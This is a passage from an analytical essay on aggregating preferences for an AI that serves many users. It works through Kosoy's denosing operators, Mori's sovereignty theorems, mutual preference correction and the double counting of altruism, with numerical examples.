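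This rules out the Ann who minds being behind Ben, and the Ann who wants them to live in the same place. It therefore excludes Gibbard's circle. She can still care about correlations among other people's outcomes, for example by wanting Ben and Carl to be treated alike. By a theorem of Peter Fishburn's from 1965, mutual independence holds exactly when Ann's utility splits into two parts,

$$u_A(x)=s_A(x_A)+o_A(x_{-A}),$$

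where $s_A$ is about her own life and $o_A$ is about everyone else's. This is the additive case from the section on the operator, so denosing Ann's utility gives $s_A$ plus a constant.

Mori's first theorem states that, when everyone's preferences satisfy mutual independence, society respects individual sovereignty if and only if its utility is

$$W(x)=w_1s_1(x_1)+\dots+w_ns_n(x_n)$$

with every weight positive. Preferences about other people can affect the weights but nothing else.

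The proof first shows that society is also indifferent to correlations. Suppose two gambles differ only in how Ann's outcomes are correlated with everyone else's. Mutual independence makes Ann indifferent between them, and sovereignty then requires society to be indifferent too. Society's utility therefore splits into a part about Ann and a part about everyone else, and likewise for Ben and each of the others.

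We can move from one outcome to another by changing one person's entry at a time. Each step changes society's utility by an amount that depends only on that person's old and new outcomes. The total change is the sum of these amounts, so society's utility is a sum of functions, one for each person's life. Sovereignty requires the function for Ann's life to rank gambles over her own outcomes exactly as $s_A$ does. It must therefore be $s_A$ on a different scale, and her weight is the factor that converts between the units.

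The theorem is surprising because sovereignty concerns only choices that affect one person, yet it prevents other-regarding preferences from counting in choices that affect a thousand people, except through their effect on the weights. A planner who lets Ann's sympathy for Ben count directly when a tax would affect them both must override somebody's preference about their own life in some other case.

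In the two-copy example, reading lowers the prude's own utility by 1 and raises the lewd reader's by 1. Society therefore most prefers that only the lewd reader read, whatever positive weights it gives the two men. Stage one produces this outcome, and society never moves on from it, although both men want it to.

### When one life can't change alone

Sometimes one person's outcome can't change unless someone else's does. For example, if three people must occupy three houses, nobody can move alone. No two gambles then differ only in Ann's prospects, so sovereignty places no restriction on society. We also can't tell from Ann's preferences whether she dislikes an allocation because of her own house or because of who gets the other two. With a fourth, empty house, people can move one at a time. Mori proves that the theorem holds whenever such one-person changes connect all the feasible outcomes.

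Sen's original example, with its single copy of the book, meets this condition because the prude can put the book down before the lewd reader picks it up. The theorem therefore applies, and society prefers that the lewd reader read it. But if one of the two men had to read the book, the remaining outcomes would differ in both men's lives, and society could follow their shared wish that the prude read it. So whether society may respect a unanimous preference can depend on whether the book can be left on the shelf, even though neither man is choosing that option.

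Beliefs cause a different problem. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about how likely three states of the world are, and there are two plans that help them in different states:

| State | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Plan 1 helps | Plan 2 helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ¼ | Both | Nobody |
| 2 | ¼ | ¼ | Ann | Ben |
| 3 | ¼ | ½ | Nobody | Both |

Ann thinks that Ben has an even chance of benefiting under either plan, while her own chance is ¾ under plan 1 and ¼ under plan 2. She therefore believes that only her own prospects are at stake and that she should get plan 1. Ben likewise thinks that only his are at stake and that he should get plan 2. Society can't defer to both, so Mori limits sovereignty to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on, which is enough to recover the weighted sum. People who argue about whether a drug user harms only himself often disagree in the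 same way, and letting each person decide about their own life won't settle such arguments.

### Weights from other people's concern

The first theorem allows any positive weights. Mori proposes to derive them from the preferences about other people's lives that the theorem otherwise excludes. When Ann gives to one charity and not another, she is comparing the people they help. Society could set the weights by taking some average of everyone's comparisons.

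To do this, he assumes that everybody's utility is itself a weighted sum of everyone's self-regarding utilities, with positive weights. So Ann cares at least slightly about Ben, and what she wants for him is what he wants for himself. In the following example, which uses Mori's numbers, Ben and Carl each care about Ann as much as about themselves, but only an eighth as much about each other:

| Weight on | Ann's life | Ben's life | Carl's life |
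|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's preferences | 1 | 1 | ⅛ |
| Carl's preferences | 1 | ⅛ | 1 |
| Society | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Society's weight on each life is the geometric mean of the column above it, which here is the cube root of the product of the three entries. For Ben's life, this is the cube root of ⅛, or ½. An improvement in Ann's life therefore counts twice as much as an equal improvement in Ben's.

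Only the comparisons have meaning, since the units of self-regarding utility are arbitrary. Halving the unit for Ben's life would halve every number in his column, including society's, and society would make the same choices. The geometric mean also gives the same answer in both directions. The three people weigh Ann's life against Ben's at 1, 1 and 8, with a geometric mean of 2, and Ben's against Ann's at 1, 1 and ⅛, with a geometric mean of ½. The ordinary averages are about 3.3 and 0.7, which contradict each other, because if Ann counts 3.3 times as much as Ben, then Ben must count about 0.3 times as much as Ann.

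The second theorem states that this is the only method that meets three conditions, provided there are at least three people:

- If everyone has the same preferences, society has them too.
- It doesn't matter which person holds which preferences.
- When a choice affects only some people, society considers only how everyone feels about those people.

Mori calls the last condition *independence of outside concerns*. If a choice affects only Ann and Ben, nobody's opinion of Carl should make a difference. Society's rate of exchange between Ann's life and Ben's then depends only on the individuals' rates between those two. For society and for each individual, the rate between Ann and Ben multiplied by the rate between Ben and Carl must equal the rate between Ann and Carl. Averaging the products of individuals' rates must therefore give the same result as multiplying the averages. Since the averaging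 rule must also treat everybody alike and return the shared rate when they all agree, society's rate is the geometric mean, which is the product of the $n$th roots of the $n$ people's rates.

This lets kindness affect the outcome again. In the earlier example, Ann loses 5 by cooking and Ben gains 4 from the meal, so society should have her cook if Ben's weight is more than 1.25 times hers. Ann gives Ben 1.5 times her own weight, since his gain of 4 is worth 6 to her. Suppose Ben gives himself twice Ann's weight and Carl weighs them equally. Society's ratio is then the cube root of 1.5 × 2 × 1, about 1.44, so Ann cooks without a second stage of bargaining.

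But the method doesn't apply to most of the preferences that led Kosoy to propose a correction. The prude doesn't want for the lewd reader what the lewd reader wants for himself, and the people who want to punish X give his welfare a negative weight. Mori's assumption excludes both kinds of preference. His first theorem covers them but doesn't determine the weights.

Milder hostility does affect people's weights. Mori acknowledges that society's weights reflect people's prejudices, and that somebody with many friends or a large family may count for more than somebody without them. If half of a large population gave Ben a ten-thousandth of the weight that the other half gave him, his weight would fall to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. Mori suggests that his formula could describe how existing political systems compare people's interests, in which case the danger of prejudice is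 a reason to have courts and a constitution that don't simply follow public preferences.

Becoming more selfish can also increase a person's weight. Suppose Ann and two other people each care ten times as much about themselves as about either of the others, so their weights are equal. If Ann becomes a hundred times more selfish and the others stay the same, her weight rises to about 4.6 times either of the others'. In a population of a thousand, her advantage would be under half a per cent, because each person contributes only one of a thousand rates. But if a whole class of people became more selfish together, and cared less about everyone outside the class, they could increase their weights substantially.

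### Giving up the Pareto principle

In Mori's three-person example, consider a change that costs Ann 11 and gives Ben and Carl 10 each. Ann cares about all three equally, so she gains 9 on her full preferences. Ben loses 11 through his concern for Ann, gains 10 for himself and gains 1.25 through his slight concern for Carl, which comes to +0.25. Carl's total is the same. All three want the change, but society's total is

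$$-11+\tfrac12\times10+\tfrac12\times10=-1,$$

so society rejects it.

This is harder to accept than the case of the prude, where society refused to let two men make their own lives worse in order to meddle in each other's. Ann wants to make a sacrifice that would benefit Ben and Carl, and they want her to make it. Society stops her because Ben and Carl don't care much about each other, which gives them low weights. Different weights would allow this sacrifice, but they wouldn't prevent such conflicts in general, because society's utility under sovereignty contains only self-regarding preferences, while people's unanimous wishes may depend on what they want for others.

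Giving unanimity priority, as Chang suggests, would let all three have the change. But the planner would then have to give up either sovereignty or a ranking without cycles, for the reason Sen gave.

### Keeping the Pareto principle

In *The ethical mirror*, Eden and Piacquadio (2025) make the opposite choice and keep the Pareto principle. As in Mori's model, each person's utility is the sum of a part about their own consumption and a part about how consumption is distributed in society. They find that the parts about other people then determine social welfare almost completely. For example, people's aversion to income inequality among strangers puts tight limits on how averse to inequality society can be. If people are paternalistic about other people's choices, society has to be paternalistic too.

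The result covers any social welfare function that respects the Pareto principle, but Harsanyi's weighted sum is enough to show where the effect comes from. Suppose a transfer from a rich person to a poor one changes each one's utility by at most 100. A million other people have a slight opinion about the transfer, worth 0.001 to each. If everyone has equal weight and these opinions all point the same way, they add up to 1,000, far more than the two people's own stakes.

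Each person has a single weight, which applies both to their preferences about their own life and to their opinions about other people's lives. A planner who wants to give an onlooker's opinions less weight must therefore also give less weight to that onlooker's preferences about their own life. Reducing everyone's weight by the same proportion changes nothing, because only the ratios between weights matter. In a large population, each person's preferences about their own life are counted alongside a great many other people's opinions about it.

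This is also the clearest version of the double-counting complaint. Mori cites the economist Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1993 that if Ann cares about Ben's consumption, an analysis that includes her concern counts his consumption twice. If a million people share her concern, his consumption can be counted a million times. Hart's reply to Dworkin applies here too, but it doesn't make the result easier for Ben to accept, since his own wishes about his life hardly affect it.

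Eden and Piacquadio say their result bears on whether people's ethical views tell us anything about what is ethical. If most people dislike great inequality among strangers, a society that shares their view may be attractive. But Barry's objection from the previous section applies more strongly here, because the Paretian planner set out to combine people's interests and ends up with little besides their opinions about one another.

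Kosoy's procedure gives the onlookers less power than this, since they can't outvote Ben about his private practice. But the rich person in the last example has the same protection. If stage one leaves him with a large income, the million people who think it's too large can't reduce it in stage two without his agreement.

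## Choosing whose preferences to discount more strongly

Requiring everyone's agreement protects the rich person from a million onlookers, but it also protects someone who would rather have everyone die than let another child be born. Ordinary denosing doesn't remove that preference, because $y$ includes whether more people are born. Kosoy suggested a stronger correction for people with extreme views but didn't say exactly who should receive it.

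### Strong denosing

Strong denosing, which Kosoy calls "amplified denosing", maximises over $y$ as well as over other users' experiences:

$$(D_i^{+}u)(x_i,x_{-i},y)=\max_{x',\,y'}\,u(x_i,x',y').$$

The result depends only on $x_i$, the person's own experience history. Suppose Carl is an antinatalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence. His own life is worth 1 more to him than death, but a world in which children are born is worse for him by 5.

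| Outcome | Carl's utility | After denosing | After strong denosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users live on, no children | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Users live on, children | −4 | −4 | 1 |

With only the ordinary correction, Carl vetoes every agreement that allows children, however many people want them. After strong denosing, he has no objection in stage one, because the formula evaluates his life as if nobody were ever born. Stage two restores his original utility, but by then children are part of the starting point, and he can only try to offer other people something in return for having fewer.

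Kosoy at first considered removing people like Carl from the bargaining altogether. Another commenter on the forum thought some users would almost certainly be this extreme, and asked what rule would decide whom to remove. Strong denosing is gentler than removal because Carl keeps his full claim to a good life of his own. If the AI removed him, he would depend on other users' goodwill even for that.

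One could also mix the two corrections, giving weight $\lambda$ to the strong one and $1-\lambda$ to the ordinary one. Carl's utility for a world with children would then be $1-5(1-\lambda)$, which is at least 0 when $\lambda$ is at least 0.8. If children lowered his utility by 50 instead of 5, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 0.98. So a partial correction is enough for people with moderate objections, but people with the strongest objections need nearly the full strong correction.

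The strong correction can't apply to everyone, because then nobody's corrected preferences would depend on $y$. Suppose nine people each value an unvisited forest at 3, and felling it would add 1 to Ben's comfort. If all ten people receive the strong correction, the AI fells the forest in stage one, since only Ben's comfort still counts. The other nine then have to compensate Ben in stage two to keep the forest standing. Where $y$ doesn't compete with anybody's experience, the AI has no basis for choosing $y$ in stage one, and the starting point for stage two depends on how it breaks ties. It would also have no basis for choosing how later generations live, except where that affected the users' own experiences.

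### Negative utilitarians and worried altruists

After Kosoy proposed the operator, the commenter asked again how to choose whose preferences to discount. He feared that accommodating a few people with odd moral views would require everyone else to give up a lot, and asked whether strong denosing was meant for such cases. If so, he couldn't see how to decide whom to apply it to. One might choose people who are too willing to let the bargaining fail, but that could discount the preferences of altruists who worry about vast future suffering.

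Kosoy answered that she was fine with strongly denosing negative utilitarians who would truly stick to their view, and that she didn't think there were many. A negative utilitarian holds that only reducing suffering matters, or that it matters far more than anything else. On the strict version, a perfectly happy future is no better than everyone's death, and a future with any suffering is worse.

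An altruist who worries about suffering may be much easier to satisfy. Suppose Dora values a good future at 100 compared with everyone's death, and a future in which vast numbers of minds suffer at −10,000. She accepts an agreement if the probability $p$ of the terrible future satisfies

$$100(1-p)-10{,}000p>0,$$

which means a risk of just under 1%. At a risk of 2%, her expected utility is −102, and she would rather the bargaining failed. At 0.5%, it is 49.5, and she is glad to agree.

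At 2%, Dora and a strict negative utilitarian both refuse, so someone who saw only their refusals couldn't tell them apart. But the AI could satisfy Dora by finding a safer agreement, whereas the negative utilitarian would reject that one too. This is why Kosoy's qualification, that the person must truly stick to the view, is sensible. An AI that followed it would have to check Dora's response to many possible agreements before concluding that she was unwilling to compromise.

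There is also a practical reason for overriding negative utilitarians, which depends on Kosoy's guess that they are few. She limits the users to people alive at the launch partly because the AI's builders need only their support, and the builders would lose little of it by overriding a handful of people. This reason would disappear if negative utilitarians turned out to be a tenth of the population.

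The commenter later withdrew his worry that a small group could force concessions from everyone else in the bargaining. I think he conceded too much. Large groups do have an advantage under Kosoy's procedure when people compete for resources, but if the disagreement point is everyone's death, Carl can still rule out children on his own unless he receives the strong correction.

### Five possible tests

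Besides Carl and Dora, two more cases help compare ways of selecting people for strong denosing. One is a sadist who enjoys life and wants the AI to create new minds that suffer. Ordinary denosing already deals with a wish to hurt other users. The other, which Kosoy raised herself, is a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and want it not to happen anywhere. She said she would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away from her than let other people control her life. Ordinary denosing protects gay users from this majority, but not people born later.

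Most readers will probably want to discount the sadist's wish and the majority's, keep Dora's concern, and disagree about Carl. Those are moral judgements, and a neutral test would have to reach the same answers without relying on them. Here is whom each of five tests would select:

| Test | Sadist | Carl | Dora | Disgusted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers everyone's death to likely agreements | No | Yes | If the risk is high | No |
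| Holds a rare view | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Rules out agreements that others would accept | No | Yes | If the risk is high | No |
| Has malicious preferences | Yes | No | No | Mostly no |
| Refuses to respect other people's choices | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

**Willingness to accept everyone's death.** This test requires the least moral judgement, since it only compares a person's utility for an agreement with their utility for the disagreement point. But it selects people who care so much about suffering that they would rather nobody lived, and misses the sadist, who has reason to want life to go on. The result also depends on Kosoy's choice of disagreement point. If the AI would instead maximise a random user's utility when bargaining failed, Carl would expect a world with children, because almost any user would want one. He would then have little reason to refuse an agreement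 that allowed children, and would pass the test with the same views.

**Rarity.** Rare views are most worrying when a planner adds utilities. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that a utilitarian sum favours minorities with strong opinions, a problem known as fanaticism. If 999 people each gain 1 from a policy and one fanatic loses 1,000, the total is −1, and the fanatic wins because the loss is so large. But discounting rare views would also affect people who hold them mildly. Under Nash's rule, a large number gives the fanatic no advantage beyond the veto every user has.

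The disgusted majority passes this test because it is a majority, while someone who opposed slavery where nearly everyone took it for granted would fail. The commenter expected intelligent and creative people to hold more unusual moral views, because they can reason their way to positions that their culture doesn't teach. The test could therefore single out for stronger discounting the reflective minority Dai was counting on.

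To judge how rare a view is, someone also has to decide which views count as the same, because every utility function is unique if described in enough detail. Dora belongs to a large group if we describe her as opposed to cruelty, and to a tiny one if we include her exact trade-off between a good future and a terrible one.

**Shrinking the set of agreements.** We could instead compare which agreements everyone would accept if a person received the ordinary correction and if they received the strong one. This measures only the loss that the strong correction could prevent. Someone who needs expensive medical care also leaves less for others, but this doesn't affect the comparison because neither correction changes self-regarding preferences.

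The sadist and the disgusted majority pass because both would accept agreements that go against their wishes about $y$ if the alternative were death. Carl fails if he is the only antinatalist. If there is a second antinatalist, correcting Carl alone changes nothing, because the other still vetoes children. The same is true in reverse, so both pass. We could test them as a group, but then we again have to decide which views are the same.

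People can also have incompatible demands. Suppose another user would rather have everyone die at once than live in a world where no more children are born. If Carl is also bargaining, no agreement is acceptable to both. Strongly denosing either of them would make an agreement possible, but the test gives no reason to choose one over the other. The commenter had pointed out that there is more than one way to remove people who would cause the bargaining to collapse. If we choose whichever of the two has fewer supporters, we are again using rarity to decide whom to discount.

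**Malice** is the only test that selects the sadist and clearly spares both Carl and Dora. Applying it requires a moral judgement about which motives are bad, and knowledge of people's motives. Even then, it misses some wishes that are just as harmful. In Cederborg's example, OldSteve would suffer because of Bob's view of an AI's duty, though Bob has no malice. Most of the disgusted majority would also escape discounting, since disgust needn't involve ill will.

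We could ignore motives and discount more strongly anyone whose utility rises when someone else's life gets worse for that person. That would include Bob, but also Ann when she wants Ben in church for his own good and he hates going, and a judge who wants a dangerous criminal in prison.

**Respect for other people's choices.** This test selects the disgusted majority, which the other tests all miss or mostly miss. It requires an account of respect, such as Suzumura's idea of a liberal individual. Blau's definition of meddling would be too narrow here, because people who feel mild disgust at other people's sex lives usually care much more about their own.

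Deciding what counts as someone's own choice is harder. A couple may regard having a child as a private matter, while Carl thinks it wrongs the child. Kosoy's private utopias raise a similar problem for Dora. Kosoy conceded that a user could create low-status people to lord over, and that this could be bad. If the created people have no claims of their own, Dora's objection interferes in the user's private life, but if they do, the user is the one who refuses to respect others. We have to decide whose choices deserve respect before we can apply the test.

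Combining the tests doesn't help much. Requiring both malice and a preference for everyone's death would select none of the four cases. Selecting anyone who meets either condition would include Dora whenever the available agreements were risky.

### Correcting preferences instead of people

All five tests select a person and then remove all of that person's preferences from $y$. If the sadist also cares about an unvisited forest, strong denosing removes that preference too, although nobody objected to it.

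A narrower correction would divide $y$ into parts. Let $v$ be what happens to newly created minds and $f$ what happens to the forest. We could then use

$$\max_{x',\,v'}u_i(x_i,x',v',f),$$

which removes the wish for suffering minds and keeps the wish for a forest, provided the two don't interact. If we apply this to everyone, we no longer have to choose whom to correct, and somebody still determines $f$. But Dora's concern for the new minds disappears along with the sadist's wish to hurt them. To keep her concern, we have to correct the sadist and leave Dora alone, or use a correction that depends on what each of them wants for the minds.

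Both ways of keeping her concern require someone to judge that some preferences are wrong. If the AI's designers make that judgement, users who disagree may not accept the result. If the users make it, the procedure needs a way to combine their judgements.

### Letting people correct one another

Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, give members of society this role. Someone may be unwilling to compromise with a preference that they regard as wrong, whether because it harms them, harms others, is inefficient for society or is morally unacceptable. In the economists' model, each person therefore has a view about how to correct everyone's preferences, and society combines the corrected versions in one of two orders:

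- Each person combines everyone's corrected preferences into an overall view of what society should do, and society then combines these views.
- For each person, society combines everybody's views about that person's preferences into a single corrected version, and then combines the corrected preferences of different people.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a private practice that the other considers wrong. If society allows both practices, Ann and Ben each gain 9. But Ann thinks Ben's gain should count for nothing, and Ben thinks the same about hers.

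| Allow both practices | Ann's corrected utility | Ben's corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 9 | 0 |
| Ben's view | 0 | 9 |

Society could instead offer both of them a substitute that neither objects to. It is worth 4 to each, and both agree that these gains should count, so all four entries are 4.

Suppose society adds different people's utilities but cautiously uses the lower figure whenever two views differ. In the first order, Ann's and Ben's totals for the practices are both 9. The substitute gets 8, so society allows the practices. In the second order, society first settles on a corrected utility of 0 for Ann and 0 for Ben, so the practices total 0 and society chooses the substitute, which still gets 8. The views and the rules for combining them are the same in both cases, so the order alone changes the choice.

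Segal and Zhou show that if the two orders give the same social ranking, society must be adding functions of the corrected utilities. With two people and a function $g$ for each entry, the social value is

$$g_{AA}(u_{AA})+g_{AB}(u_{AB})+g_{BA}(u_{BA})+g_{BB}(u_{BB}),$$

where $u_{AB}$ is Ben's utility as Ann would correct it. The order makes no difference to this sum, since it includes every entry once whether we start with the rows or the columns.

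It is less obvious why nothing else works. Mongin and Pivato (2012), in *Ranking Multidimensional Alternatives and Uncertain Prospects*, study a similar problem, in which a ranking of tables must be consistent with a ranking of their rows and a ranking of their columns, using a theory of when a ranking can be written as a sum. In our example, society must be able to evaluate Ann's row without considering Ben's, and each column without considering the other. Because rows and columns overlap, the trade-off between any two of the four entries then can't depend on the remaining two. If at least three entries matter and some conditions such as continuity hold, a ranking with this property can always be written as a sum of separate functions, one for each entry.

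The theorem doesn't specify which functions to use, and the choice can decide the outcome. If society adds the entries unchanged, the practices win by 18 to 16. If it adds their square roots, the substitute wins by 8 to 6, because square roots give less weight to large gains that only one person recognises. Multiplying the entries, as in Nash's rule, is also allowed when they are all positive, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. A function with an upper and lower limit could stop one fanatic from dominating the total, but someone would have to set the limits.

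Mutual correction can also remove the case for a trade that both people want. In the two-copy example, the prude and the lewd reader each gain 1 when they agree that only the prude will read. Suppose each man counts his own gain in full but ignores the other's wish to meddle, and so assigns the other a loss of 1. The four entries are then 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0. A planner who added the entries would reject the trade if it had even a small drawback that both men recognised.

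### What a majority would do with this power

The greater danger is that a majority will use its corrections against a minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people disapprove of Ben's relationship with another man. Each loses 0.01 from disapproval, while the relationship is worth 4 to Ben (we ignore his partner's gain for simplicity). The uncorrected total is $4-9=-5$, so a utilitarian planner forbids the relationship. Denosing would remove the disapproval and leave +4.

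If people correct one another, the 900 might count their disapproval in full and Ben's gain as nothing. The other 100 do the reverse. Averaging the 1,000 views gives

$$0.1\times4-0.9\times9=-7.7.$$

This is worse for Ben than no correction, because the majority now discounts what he wants as well as outvoting him.

The result depends on how tolerant the majority is. Segal and Zhou think people may be willing to compromise with those who regard a preference as wrong but believe society should accept it anyway. Suppose 600 of the 900 still disapprove of Ben's relationship but think society should count his gain and ignore their disapproval. Then 700 people favour the correction that protects him, and the average is $0.7\times4-0.3\times9=+0.1$, which is just enough to protect him. Ben is therefore safe if most of those who disapprove of how he lives think society should ignore their disapproval,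 but a vote among the 1,000 would then have protected him too.

We could use the same method to decide how strongly to correct Carl. If each user proposes either the ordinary correction or the strong one, and the AI averages the results, $\lambda$ is the share of users who propose the strong one. Carl loses his veto over children when at least 80% of users want him to lose it. But a large enough majority could also do this to Dora, perhaps because they find her worries inconvenient and would rather accept the risk.

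Adding up corrections may also be the wrong way to treat moral disagreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered judgements, which include moral and legal considerations. Combining everyone's preferences uniformly may be reasonable for measuring total welfare, but it is less appropriate for judgements about what is right. The view that Ben's gain shouldn't count is a judgement about what is right, and the fact that 900 people share it doesn't give Ben a reason to accept it.

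The users can't settle the matter by unanimous agreement either. Carl won't agree to a correction that removes his veto, and if the AI corrects his preferences before asking him, somebody has already decided that the correction should apply to him. This is awkward for Kosoy, who also wants a solution natural enough that people with different values would all settle on it. They might agree to apply the same operator to everyone, but are much less likely to agree on a list of exceptions, especially if they expect to be on it.

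## What correction does to altruism

Very few people are as extreme as Carl, but nearly everyone cares about somebody. Ordinary denosing removes this care wherever it concerns other users' lives. It removes a mother's wish for her son to be happy along with a neighbour's wish for him to be miserable. Some economists would also exclude the mother's wish, mainly because including it counts some people more than once.

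### Popular people and loners

Paul Milgrom made this double-counting complaint about cost-benefit analysis in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993). Double counting disadvantages people nobody else cares about.

Suppose Ben and Fay both need a medicine, but there is only one dose. Ben has 20 friends, each of whom cares about his health a tenth as much as he does. Fay has no friends. If the medicine is worth 10 to either of them, giving it to Ben adds 10 for him and 1 for each friend, or 30 in all, while giving it to Fay adds only 10. A planner who adds full utilities would choose Ben even if the medicine helped Fay almost three times as much as it helped him. If the planner left out the friends' concern, the medicine would go to whoever benefited more from it.

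Ng (1999) gives a two-person case in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*. Ben cares only about himself, while Ann cares about Ben's welfare half as much as her own.

| | Ben's welfare | Ann's welfare | Sum | Ann's utility, with her concern | Sum with her concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Counting Ann's concern for Ben makes the planner switch to option 2, which Ann likes less. Even after taking Ben into account, she prefers option 1 by 8 to 5.

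One might reply that Ben should count for more because Ann cares about him and he doesn't care about her. Ng compares this with laws against neglecting children. Those laws are meant to make parents give a child's welfare as much weight as their own, and a law that gave it more weight would overcorrect.

By 1995 Harsanyi had decided to exclude even altruistic preferences, and Ng presumes that his reason was also multiple counting. Harsanyi's earlier argument from goodwill couldn't have supported excluding them, because goodwill towards Ann is compatible with helping her to help Ben.

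### Grief and concern

Ng agrees with excluding concern for others, but he would still count how other people's lives make us feel. In another of his examples, two otherwise similar people draw lots to decide which of them will die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Her relatives' grief is a harm to them, so including it doesn't count her own loss twice.

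The loner is therefore still at a disadvantage. If each of Ben's 20 friends would suffer a loss of 1 from grief, his claim to the medicine is back at 30, and Ng would accept that figure. He excludes only preferences about Ben's welfare that go beyond any effect on the friends' own happiness.

Kosoy's operator makes much the same distinction, since Ann's grief is part of her own experience and still lowers her corrected utility. But her disgust lowers it for the same reason. If 20 people are as distressed by Ben's private practice as his friends would be by his death, the operator keeps both kinds of distress. Ng allows that practical difficulties and bad side effects may force a planner to ignore many such feelings. But a planner would need some further reason to count the grief and ignore the disgust.

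The operator can also make deception look harmless. Suppose a mother receives a letter saying that her son, who is abroad, has recovered from an illness. Her experience is the same whether or not the letter is true, and the operator replaces the son's actual life with whichever life would suit her best. In stage one, a false letter is therefore as good for her as his recovery, and better than honest bad news. Most parents would find this a poor account of what they want. Stage two can favor telling her the truth if she prefers to know it, since this would usually burden other people very little.

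### When counting altruism makes no difference

Mori cites Winter (1969), Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011) and Eden (2024), who give conditions under which an analysis reaches the same conclusions with or without other-regarding preferences. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, shows how this can happen when two friends, here called Ann and Ben, consider renting a larger apartment with a study that only Ann would use and a lounge that only Ben would use. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and another $50 for the other person to have theirs. The extra rent is $250. The benefits total $300 if we include the friends' concern for each other and $200 if we don't.

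If they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and so loses $25. Each also cares half as much about the other's loss, which adds $12.50. They are both worse off, so the total of $200 gave the right answer. The larger total included Ann's pleasure that Ben has a lounge but left out her regret that he has to pay for it. If the rent is $p$, the change in each friend's full utility is

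$$\left(100-\frac p2\right)+\frac12\left(100-\frac p2\right)=\frac32\left(100-\frac p2\right),$$

which is positive exactly when the rent is below $200. Their concern multiplies the gain or loss by one and a half but never changes its sign.

The mistake can be large. Bergstrom describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. An analyst who added up such answers without asking how people felt about other people's taxes could recommend a programme that left everyone worse off.

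But the result depends on what the friends care about. Suppose Ann wants Ben to have a lounge but doesn't mind what he pays for it, and Ben feels the same way about her study. At a rent of $250, each pays $125 and gets $150 worth of benefits, counting the other's room. They both want the apartment, so the total of $300 is right. Economists sometimes call this kind of concern paternalistic, because it doesn't follow the other person's own priorities. Bergstrom reports a similar finding by Jones-Lee that when people care specifically about others' safety, the right measure of benefits lies between the total without altruism and the total with all of it.

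It also matters whether people have already made the gifts they want to make. Ann gave up 5 units to cook a meal that gave Ben 4, so on private values alone the meal was a waste, although both of them wanted it. Ann valued each unit of benefit to Ben at 1.5. If she could have transferred some of her own comfort to him directly, she would have preferred that to cooking, because she would have given up only 4 units to provide the same benefit, which was worth 6 to her. Once she had given so much that another unit for Ben was worth no more to her than a unit for herself, she would no longer want to cook.

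Bergstrom proves a general version of this for public goods such as parks. He assumes that each person's concern for others follows those people's own valuations, that there is no gift left that everyone would welcome, and that costs and preferences have suitably smooth, convex shapes. Under these assumptions, increasing a public good can benefit everyone only if people's private valuations of a small increase add up to at least its cost. Without the assumption about gifts, a small amount of pure waste combined with a welcome gift could still benefit everyone.

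These results are about whether everyone can gain. A planner who adds utilities needs a different condition. If $v_i$ is person $i$'s self-regarding utility and $c_{ij}$ is how much $i$ cares about $j$, then $v_j$ has a total weight of

$$1+\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij},$$

or one plus all the concern that $j$ receives. Including altruism changes nothing if everyone receives the same amount, because all the weights then rise together. Ben's friends gave him a weight of 3, while Fay's was 1.

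We can't infer from what people buy whether their concern for others matters for policy. Manski shows that, if preferences are suitably separable and each person has only an infinitesimal effect on others, people choose as if they were self-centred. Someone who cares about equality buys the same groceries as someone who doesn't, because her purchases don't noticeably affect the distribution of income. But if she were setting taxes, she might give up some of her own prosperity to make incomes more equal.

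### What a parent or donor loses

The economist Michael Hanemann rejected Milgrom's conclusion. According to Bergstrom, he thought a valuation based on altruism was as legitimate as any other. Altruistic preferences are also the ones many people would least like to lose. A parent may care more about her child's health than about anything in her own life, but the corrected utility drops that preference and keeps even minor preferences about her own life, such as what she eats for breakfast.

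Ng has an extreme example to show that people really do have such concern, beyond the pleasure of seeing others happy. The Devil gives you two seconds to press a button:

- Button A gives you a happiness of 1,000 trillion units and sends everyone else to hell, at minus 1,000 trillion each.
- Button B gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion each.

If you press neither, everyone goes to hell, including you. You will forget the present world afterwards, so guilt can't spoil your happiness. Ng would press B without hesitation and expects that most people would too. But if everyone else is a user, your corrected utility favours A. It therefore badly misdescribes what you want, although it doesn't condemn anyone to hell in Kosoy's procedure, because the others' own utilities count against A.

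The correction has a more practical drawback for people who live simply in order to give. Suppose Ann, Ben and Fay divide one unit of resources. Ann needs only 1% of it to be completely satisfied with her own life, and she would like Fay to have as much of the rest as possible. Ben and Fay care only about their own shares, and each has a utility equal to the square root of that share. Under Nash's rule, stage one gives Ann 1% and the others 49.5% each, so in stage two she has almost nothing to give Fay. If Ann valued her own share as the others value theirs, she would receive a third and could give Fay as much of it as she wished. Instead, half of what her frugality saves goes to Ben, although she wanted it to go to Fay.

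A defender of denosing can say that this is fair to Ben, whose claim shouldn't shrink because Ann prefers Fay. The loner had the same complaint about Ben's friends. But the defence relies on Fay being a user herself. If Ann had wanted to spend the resources on people who weren't users, stage one would have counted that wish.

### Fairness to people who start caring

The case for leaving altruism out gets stronger when altruists would otherwise lose by being altruistic. *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions* (Bell and Keeney, 2009) describes a couple, Joan and Dan, who are choosing a restaurant. Each tries to pick what the other would like. They end up at a French restaurant and discover over dinner that both would have preferred the Thai one.

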